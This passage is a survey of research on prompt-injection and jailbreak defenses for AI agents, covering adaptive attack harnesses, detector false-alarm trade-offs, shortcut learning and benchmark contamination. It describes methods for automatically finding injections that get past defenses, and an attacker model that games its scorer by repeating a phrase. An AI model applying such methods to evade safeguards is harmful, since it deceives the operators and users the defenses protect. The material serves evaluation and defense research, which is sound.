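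Two of the other four defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, aim to stop jailbreaks, and the researchers tested them on HarmBench. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, an automatically optimized safety instruction, and in 100% against Circuit Breakers. The gradient-based attacker succeeded in 96% of cases against RPO. The last two defenses, StruQ and Data Sentinel, protect models that only write text against prompt injection, and both failed in every case tested.

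Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search attacker reached a 76% success rate even without knowing that the defense was there, and 95% with full knowledge of its design. The attacker could succeed without that knowledge because some of its attacks happened to work only in the run with the user's real request.

Llama 3.3 is also Meta SecAlign's base model, so it can serve as the undefended control in a test for overfitting. The default attack succeeded against Llama 3.3 in 35% of cases and the search attacker in 100%, compared with 5% and 96% against Meta SecAlign. The training therefore helped a lot against the older default attack but hardly at all against the newer search attacker. This doesn't prove overfitting, because no defense can show much advantage against an attack that breaks nearly everything.

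When the search attacker succeeded, it needed a median of 14 queries against Llama 3.3 and 37 against Meta SecAlign. Meta SecAlign's training made successful attacks take more queries, but 37 is a small obstacle for anyone who can test attacks on their own copy of the model.

### People against automated search

The contest and the search attacker had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of task, model and defense. The contestants collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search attacker succeeded in 69% of them.

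This comparison favors the people because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred tried, while the search attacker had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search attacker did better than the other two. The contest therefore shows that large groups of motivated people find weaknesses that one automated run misses, but not that a typical skilled person beats the search attacker.

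The contest is a poor guide to how much each defense helped. Participants faced each scenario with and without the defense, and didn't know which was which. For four of the six models tested with spotlighting, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defense than without it. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. This is more likely due to differences in who attacked the defended and undefended scenarios, and how often, than to spotlighting making the models easier to attack.

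### Limits of the re-attacks

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power and wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, regardless of the resources required. They argue that a defense offers no real security if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors, which is the usual standard in cryptography. They accept that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers, but a company deciding whether to install a cheap detector also needs to know how many ordinary attackers it would stop.

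For each defense, they picked the attacker they thought most likely to succeed, and they generally kept the benchmark its designers had used. They warn that the scores are not necessarily comparable between defenses. For example, RPO's 98% and PIGuard's 71% come from different attackers, benchmarks and definitions of success. Even within the AgentDojo table, PIGuard's lower attack success rates came with a large drop in the share of ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74% without it to 39% with it.

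Their twelve defenses also did not include the three with the best structural reasons to survive: the tool filter, CaMeL and a similar defense. All three plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, so in most of the 80 cases no wording could have made the attack succeed.

Automated attackers can also learn to satisfy the scoring program without breaking the defense. The reinforcement-learning attacker did this against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

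He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the defenses, the most successful static attack on each succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. But the team ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may account for some of the difference.

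### AutoDojo

An attacker who plants text on a web page usually can't see the agent's reasoning or a detector's scores. *AutoDojo*, the June 2026 harness by Ma and colleagues, tests defenses against this more limited attacker, who doesn't know which defense is installed and learns only how many attacks succeeded.

AutoDojo starts by ranking existing attacks by how often each works. A language model takes this ranking as input, proposes possible reasons why some attacks did better, and generates one new attack. AutoDojo places the new attack in the data, runs the defended agent on every user task that involves reading that data, and adds the number of successes to the ranking. After six rounds, it reports the best of the new attacks. The same text has to work for many different user requests, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user was going to ask. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues'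 search attacker could write a separate text for each case.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five main models. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo cases:

| Defense | Benign utility | Default attack | AutoDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in data | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting (delimiting) | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
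| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

PIGuard had blocked the default attack completely, but AutoDojo got past it in 28% of cases. On the other four models, AutoDojo's success rate was between 0.8% and 10.5%. It was lowest on Claude Haiku 4.5, where AutoDojo succeeded in only 1.8% of cases even without a defense.

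The last four defenses in the table restrict what the agent may do, and AutoDojo had its lowest success rates against them. Progent, for example, derives a set of permitted tool calls from the user's request and blocks everything else. The attack success rate against Progent on GPT-4o-mini fell by two cases out of 389, and AutoDojo did not exceed 7.7% against it on any model. Ma and colleagues designed ROPE, so an outside test of it would be useful.

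Two details of the method make these rates lower than a determined attacker could achieve. AutoDojo cannot report one of the attacks it started with, even if that attack worked better, which is why some of its rates are below those of the default attack. To save money, the harness also developed its attacks against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper language model than the versions it finally tested.

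Progent's good result also depends on the tasks. On AgentDyn, where agents have to revise their plans as they go, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defense and 6.7% with Progent. With ROPE, it completed 43.3%, and 2.9% of attacks succeeded.

AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues also revealed PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure. The rewritten attacks got past the detector more easily but were less effective at getting the agent to follow them. Doubling the number of rounds to twelve raised the rate only to 30.8%. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search attacker had success rates between 49% and 71% against PIGuard, but the two studies report PIGuard results for different models, so the attackers' budgets may not fully explain the difference.

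### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the user leaves to the data. A request to change an address is fully specified if it includes the new address. A request to pay the bill in a certain file states the action but leaves the amount and recipient to the file. A request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves even the choice of action to the list.

| GPT-4o-mini under AutoDojo | Fully specified | Details left open | Action left open |
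| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |

If the agent is already looking for something to do, an attack can look like ordinary data rather than a command, so a detector has little to recognize. Attack success rates against Progent stay low because its limits don't depend on how the text is written.

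The last column is based on only four user tasks, combined with various attack goals to make 24 cases. AgentDyn has more such tasks, and the pattern reappeared in its shopping and software development tasks. It did not reappear in the daily-life tasks, where undefended agents were about equally vulnerable to all three kinds. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It also means the same defense can score differently on two benchmarks because one has more precise requests.

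### Fifteen rounds instead of one

In AutoDojo, the attacker learns only from counts of successes. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the attacker also reads the target's replies. One language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers every earlier attempt, but the target starts each round with no memory of the others, like an assistant that opens a new session for each email. The benchmark's 21 scenarios include approving code and drafting replies to customers.

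Jain and colleagues used three leading models as both attackers and targets, for a total of 945 contests.

| Target | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. At 1% per round, 15 independent attempts would succeed about 14% of the time, which is not far below the result for Gemini. A second experiment, on three of the scenarios, tested whether attackers learned from earlier attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that also had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none.

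The contrast between the first round and the fifteenth is partly due to the scenarios, which Jain and colleagues revised during development to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. Other suites might show a smaller difference. The targets had no working tools, so a successful attack could make the model write something forbidden but not carry out a harmful action. In a separate test, letting the target remember the conversation reduced the success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%, so the result depends on what the attacker and the target remember as well as on the models.

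### Adaptive harnesses as new targets

Harnesses that revise their attacks are becoming more common. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, has a mode that uses the agent's response to rewrite each failed attack. Developers could tune their defenses to these harnesses just as they did to fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues warned that automated attacks "should not be treated as a target for defenses".

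Ma and colleagues reply that a developer can train a detector on AutoDojo's attacks, but that AutoDojo will then write new ones against the improved detector. This is an advantage over a fixed list, but it doesn't fully answer the concern, because AutoDojo always uses the same kind of search, and a defense might learn to resist whatever that search tends to produce. Image classifiers trained on FGSM learned to resist FGSM and little else, even though the program computed new attacks throughout training.

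He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on ordinary static attacks and on attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker that itself learns by reinforcement and had settled on variations of two templates. After training, the average success rate of unfamiliar static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and that of a different search program fell from 57.5% to 40%. However, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. He and colleagues conclude that the training failed to improve robustness to attacks held out from training, but their results show some general protection, though it was uneven. The model also completed fewer ordinary tasks after training (49.5%, down from 61.9%).

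To fix this, they reward the attacker for variety as well as success, and train the defended model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against the resulting defense, or at most three times in 40 test cases. He and colleagues ran these attacks themselves, and the designers of many earlier defenses also reported low attack success rates before outsiders attacked those defenses.

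An adaptive harness can become a static test if people reuse its output. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally worked against, but in only 11.8% against the other two models. A new model could therefore do well on such a collection just because the attacks were written for a different model. AutoDojo's library of ready-made attacks is convenient for quick comparisons but has the same weakness.

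The attacking model can also become outdated. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating agents search for attacks on Google's Gemini models, with the defenses outside the models switched off. The table shows success rates within 150 queries on 100 invented scenarios.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
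| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Neither of the two weaker attackers ever succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, so a harness that used only those attackers would have given it a perfect score. With the strongest attacker and up to 320 queries, 34% of attacks succeeded. The attack goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. A model has less reason to refuse these than theft, so success rates might be lower for attacks with criminal goals.

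Kurakin and colleagues had trouble comparing their method with others because few researchers release their adaptive attackers, partly for fear of misuse. They describe Meta's Prompt Siren as the only open attacker that others can rerun, but AutoDojo is another. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, this time with Google's outside defenses switched on. Prompt Siren's attack succeeded in only two scenarios, while their own attacker succeeded in six, using at most 25 queries per scenario.

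A developer who had run only Prompt Siren might have taken two successes out of 80 as proof of adaptive robustness. *RAISED* (October 2026), a paper presenting a defense, avoids this mistake. It reports that an adaptive attack program run against its model received no signal it could use to improve its attempts. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against static attacks.

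## Prompt-injection detectors and their training data, 2025 and 2026

A prompt-injection detector may do very well on one public set of old attacks and miss nearly all of another, often because its developers trained it on text that resembles the first set.

### Training a detector and choosing its threshold

Most detectors are small language models retrained to classify text as harmless or as an injection. PIGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked, is typical. Li and Liu (2024), who originally called it InjecGuard, trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from public datasets. Training adjusts the model until injections score close to 1 and harmless texts close to 0. In use, the detector screens each tool output before the agent reads it and blocks any output that scores above a threshold.

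The usual threshold is 0.5. A higher one causes fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, measured this trade-off for Meta's detector PromptGuard:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

Meta had reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, but on its own test data.

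A detector that flags everything catches every attack, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. To compare detectors at a 1% rate, a tester runs each one on many harmless texts, sets its threshold so that only 1% of those texts score above it, and then counts the attacks that score above it.

Even 1% is a lot for an agent. Suppose a task requires the agent to read ten tool outputs, and one false alarm is enough to stop it. If false alarms are independent, then

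chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

At its default setting, PromptGuard flags 2.9% of harmless outputs, so about a quarter of such tasks would fail with no attacker present. To limit failures to 1% of tasks, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of harmless outputs.

Researchers still often use a 1% false-alarm rate, partly for practical reasons. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) chose it in *GATE AI*, a report on their own detector, as roughly the rate above which users start to ignore or bypass a detector. It is also easier to measure than a stricter limit. In a test with 600 harmless outputs, a 1% rate means six false alarms, but a 0.1% rate means less than one. Jacob and colleagues used about 24,000 inputs, so they could measure lower rates. Their own best detector caught 94.8% of attacks at 1% but only 65.3% at 0.1%.

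### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but has little to do with what makes a text an attack. For example, the word "ignore" appears in many injections, so a detector can learn to flag any text that contains it, including a programmer's question about how to ignore a warning. Li and Liu wrote 339 harmless sentences containing such words, and PromptGuard flagged more than 99% of them.

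PIGuard's developers looked for its shortcuts by giving it every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. None of these is an attack by itself, so any that it flagged was a shortcut. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged words, added them to the training data and retrained the detector. Its accuracy on the 339 sentences rose from 64% to 87%.

Differences in format or style between attacks and harmless texts can also give a detector a shortcut. If all the harmless training texts are office emails and all the attacks are short commands, the detector only has to recognize an email. It will do equally well on test texts from the same two sources. The one-byte detector similarly did well on the DARPA data because the attacks came from unfamiliar addresses.

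### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this kind of testing overstates how well detectors perform, using about 105,000 examples from 18 public datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, injections and harmless text. The detectors were simple classifiers that used a language model's internal state as it processed each text.

In ordinary cross-validation, a tester shuffles the examples from all the datasets together, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been tested on, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester trains on all but one dataset and tests on the one left out.

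Fomin scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5. With Llama 3.1 as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The detector scored the harmless text above the attack in about one pair in 250 under cross-validation, and in about one in 11 when the test dataset was left out. Across four underlying models, the AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 higher under cross-validation.

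When Fomin left the Enron dataset of ordinary office emails out of training, the detector flagged 17% of those emails as attacks. The main remaining sources of email were two injection datasets, one entirely malicious and the other 95% malicious, so the detector may have learned to associate email with attacks.

Some of the drop on other datasets probably occurred because leaving out a dataset can remove a whole kind of attack from the training data. One dataset, for example, supplied all the attempts to extract a password. Without those examples, even a detector that didn't rely on shortcuts could do worse on that dataset.

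Fomin also looked for shortcuts directly, using a tool that breaks a model's internal state into features that are easier to interpret. The classifier gives each feature a weight. For each feature, Fomin calculated

share retained = smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight with that dataset left out / weight with all datasets)

and counted the feature as a dataset shortcut if it retained less than half its weight. One feature retained only 3% when a particular dataset was missing, so nearly all its apparent value had come from that dataset. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 and 44% on Google's Gemma 3. These percentages depend on the cutoff. On Llama 3.1, they ranged from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

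Removing the shortcuts on Llama 3.1 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the gap. None of seven standard remedies closed it. The gap is still solid evidence that ordinary cross-validation overestimates how well a detector will perform on text from a new source.

AUC can mislead too, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard had a higher AUC than PIGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but PIGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (20.4% against 12.8%). *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also found that the best detector changed with the test data.

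### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Fomin trained new detectors for the experiment. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors that developers could already download. Liu used three benchmarks: AgentDojo, BIPIA and tau-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

Liu first collected tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo lists the tool calls that solve each of its 97 user tasks. Liu ran these calls with no attack in the data and no language model, and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 outputs, and the same method produced 1,533 from tau-bench.

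To produce injected outputs, Liu planted AgentDojo's attacks in AgentDojo's data, replayed the same calls and labeled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first searched the outputs for the attack text. But AgentDojo rearranges long text when it formats data, so the search missed every output containing one of the attacks and labeled it harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

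Tau-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu added InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions to product names, which a seller on a real marketplace could write. For BIPIA, Liu used only attacks from the half reserved for testing.

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate, and the last gives the share of clean AgentDojo outputs flagged at the default threshold.

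| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | Tau-bench | False alarms at default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% | 0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% |
| Protect AI (version 2) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% |

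PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Six other detectors caught more than 60% of AgentDojo's attacks, so the attacks were not simply harder to detect. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73% of them, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test, and many of those scored as high as the attacks. It gave a message confirming a password change the maximum score of 1.00. On the clean outputs, its false alarms would have stopped 58 of the 97 tasks.

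Li and Liu designed PIGuard not to react to suspicious words, but it reacted to unfamiliar formatting. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, it still caught only 3% of attacks.

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of detectors and asks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

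tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Of the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen detectors, 53 were in the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo and 52 were in the opposite order, so tau was 0.01. Knowing which of two detectors did better on BIPIA didn't help predict which would do better on AgentDojo.

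The rankings on AgentDojo and tau-bench agreed somewhat more, with a tau of 0.28. With only fifteen detectors, that could be chance, but a moderate relationship is also possible. The two agent benchmarks agreed more closely when the detectors were ranked by false-positive rate at their default thresholds, with a tau of 0.67. A developer can therefore learn something useful about false alarms from another agent's tool outputs, but much less about missed attacks.

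These detection rates are optimistic because the attacks were static and because Liu chose a new threshold for each benchmark using that benchmark's own harmless texts. A deployed detector normally keeps one threshold. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds that gave a 1% false-positive rate on short prompts and then kept them for BIPIA's emails and tables. The false-positive rate rose to 40% for Protect AI's detector and to 14.5% for the larger PromptGuard 2.

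### PIGuard's training data

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for text from the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, half of them harmless and half with an attack inserted. These inputs were complete emails, tables and programming answers, in the same form as the test.

BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and none of the test attacks appeared in PIGuard's training data. Memorized attack text can't explain much of the score, because PIGuard's detection rate rose only from 95.1% to 97.9% when Liu also tested it on attacks from the training half. But the same researchers wrote both halves and inserted them into the same kinds of document. The training data also included 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which may have helped PIGuard avoid false alarms on them.

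This is benchmark overfitting, but more to the form of the inputs than to particular attacks. A second overlap supports that reading. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu put all 62 into tau-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine. Training on the attack text gave PIGuard no measurable advantage in the new format. With only nine attacks outside the training data, a small advantage could have gone undetected, but a large one probably would not have.

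Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had no known overlap between its training data and any of the tests. Liu checked the five public datasets in that training data that contained attacks on agents and found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. The search could find only exact copies, so it might have missed paraphrases. The training data did contain instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, which is the kind of input an agent's detector has to screen.

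Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs. The evidence for this is good for PIGuard but weaker for detectors in general. Horizon-Labs is also newer and larger than PIGuard and can process four times as much text at once, and any of these differences could have helped it. PromptGuard 2 caught 69.4% of AgentDojo's attacks, although its documentation mentions no training on agents' inputs. Prismor did well on AgentDojo after training on ordinary prompts. Liu attributes this to the style of AgentDojo's attacks, which address the model openly, like attacks typed straight into a chatbot.

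Liu also tried two general-purpose language models as detectors, giving them the user's request and asking whether each tool output contained an attempt to make the agent do something else. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks. Llama 3.1, one of the two, had training data ending six months before AgentDojo's release, so it could not have memorized that benchmark.

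No detector did well on everything. PIGuard caught 93% of the BIPIA injections that ask for an unrelated but harmless task, while the next best detector caught 39% and Horizon-Labs no more than 20%. A developer who chose Horizon-Labs for its results on agents would miss most of the injections of this type that PIGuard catches, at least in emails and tables like BIPIA's.

### The Mozilla.ai comparison

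These differences matter because developers use benchmark results to choose detectors. In 2025 Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, compared ten detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect prompt injection. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in BIPIA's emails and 94% of those in its tables, and was the only detector that did consistently well on both.

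Li and Liu had listed BIPIA among PIGuard's training sources, so indirect injection was not new to PIGuard, although the comparison described it as an unfamiliar task for all the detectors. The harmless examples came from a different dataset of ordinary chatbot prompts, so a detector could also score well by distinguishing emails and tables from chat. Even so, the published figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. At that rate, a task with ten tool outputs would have about a 94% chance of at least one false alarm.

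WashU, where researchers developed PIGuard, repeated the original article's result in a news item titled *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla*, reporting that PIGuard had ranked first among all the models tested.

Liu could explain PIGuard's score only because its developers were unusually open. Of the other fourteen detectors, only Horizon-Labs had published enough for a similar check. Wolf Defender came second on AgentDojo. Its documentation reports an evaluation on attacks taken from AgentDojo, but its training data is not public.

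## Withheld and regenerated attack sets, 2024 to 2026

PIGuard's developers trained it on material from BIPIA. Benchmark makers have tried four main ways to prevent such overlap between training and test data, whether accidental or deliberate.

| Design | Obstacle to training on the test | Main cost | Who can check a score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated dataset | Users must log in and accept a license | Very little | Anyone who accepts the license |
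| Regenerated prompts | New prompts replace the old ones | Computing time for each new edition | Anyone with the code and prompts |
| Public competition | People invent new attacks for each round | Prizes, staff and weeks of work | Mainly organizers, sponsors and government institutes |
| Private test set | Only the organizer has the attacks | The organizer must run every test | Reviewers whom the organizer approves |

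### License terms on SORRY-Bench

SORRY-Bench is a collection of requests that a chatbot might be expected to refuse. The *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) describes 440 basic requests in 44 categories and 8,800 more that reword them in 20 ways, for example with misspellings or in other languages. Most of the basic requests are new, but some come from ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench.

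Anyone can download the data from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, after accepting a license. Users may not pass the data on and must delete their copies if the makers ask. This should keep the requests off ordinary web pages, where AI companies might accidentally collect them as training text.

Restricting access to SORRY-Bench does little to stop a developer who wants the data. PyRIT, Microsoft's public tool for testing AI systems, can fetch it for any user who supplies a Hugging Face access token. The license's only explicit limit on training is that it must not be "for any harmful purpose". Training a model to refuse these particular requests is hardly harmful, but it would make the model's benchmark score unreliable.

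The makers also date each version so that papers can state which one they used. In the March 2025 version, they removed the "impersonation" category because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less complied with such requests. Dropping a category that most models fail improves their average scores, so results from different versions aren't directly comparable.

### Regenerated prompts

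In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tried to make a benchmark that is easy to replace. Their system, JBDistill, uses existing jailbreak programs to turn 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into attack prompts against four small open models. It then keeps the 500 prompts that jailbreak the most of these models. When these prompts become too familiar, researchers can run the process again, optionally with newer models and attacks.

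The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten other models, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool. But when most prompts work on most models, the models' scores bunch together. The selected prompts reliably distinguished 71% of the possible pairs of models, compared with 87% for the random prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also built a new edition with none of the original prompts, to see whether it would rank the models the same way. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.822, which means 41 of the 45 pairs of models were in the same order in both.

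However, both editions started from the same public requests and used the same jailbreak programs, so a defense that had learned to recognize the style of those programs would do well on both. Regenerating the prompts therefore guards against memorization, but guarding against a learned style requires adding different attacks.

### Attacks from public competitions

Gray Swan, the security firm whose benchmark Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4.5, pays people to find new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The organizers put 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark called ART and planned a private leaderboard to prevent misuse and overfitting to known attacks.

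A later contest covered only indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every exploratory attempt, so they aren't comparable with AgentDojo's. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, so uneven effort probably doesn't explain the differences.

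Gray Swan put 2,679 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and published the software for running it, but made only 95 attacks public. All 95 had worked on the open model Qwen but not on any closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full benchmark.

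This is sensible protection against misuse, since the 95 attacks are of little use against leading commercial products, but that also makes them a weak test. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the benchmark, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A researcher with only the public attacks could easily overestimate a defense.

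Sharing the attacks with the companies that have the most reason to train on them does less to prevent overfitting. Gray Swan did so to support robustness research, but the attacks are then no longer a fair test of those companies' next models.

Dziemian and colleagues plan to address this with regular rounds that use new scenarios and the latest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the contest up to August 2026 and includes it in its account of Beam's security testing.

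Hidden tests can also expose overfitting by attackers. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition in which 22 teams each built an attacking agent and a defending one on the same open model. A public leaderboard used ten scenarios, and the final ranking used 21 hidden ones. Between the two rankings, one team fell and another rose by at least 13 places each. The team that fell had built an attacker that identified the scenario and then chose an attack made for it, while the other had used methods that didn't depend on the scenario. Two teams aren't much evidence, but the difference in their designs fits the result.

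### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

The industry consortium MLCommons withheld much more from its benchmark of October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. The team used 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. Each system received every request in plain form and in versions disguised by known jailbreaks. The team implemented twelve attacks from research papers, practitioners and community submissions, but scored only eleven because its automatic judge had a problem with the other one.

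Maple and colleagues published the broad attack categories, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. They withheld the attack names, the disguised prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. Hiding the judge prevents developers from using it as a filter, the loophole Rando and colleagues described.

The team left out closed models, including the leading ones, partly to keep its prompts secret, because a company that hosts its own model can see every prompt sent to it. The team also wanted to avoid services whose terms might prohibit such tests.

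The benchmark's main measure of the damage done by attacks is

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

Across all eight systems, 11.08% of responses were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% under attack. The share of safe responses therefore fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points.

This average combines very different results for small and large systems. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight count equally in the average, the five larger systems must have had a mean gap of about zero.

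The gap also varied with the kind of request:

| Category | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The attacks increased unsafe responses most in the categories where systems had refused most reliably, since there were more refusals to overcome. Some of the baseline figures are based on very few unsafe responses, such as the 1.56% for violent crimes, which is 3 out of 192.

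The judge is a bigger source of uncertainty. On 859 human-labeled responses, it rated 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The second rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because even a perfectly safe system would then have 37.9% of its responses flagged, and the measured rates were far lower. The labeled responses all came from attacks and were presumably harder to judge than typical ones.

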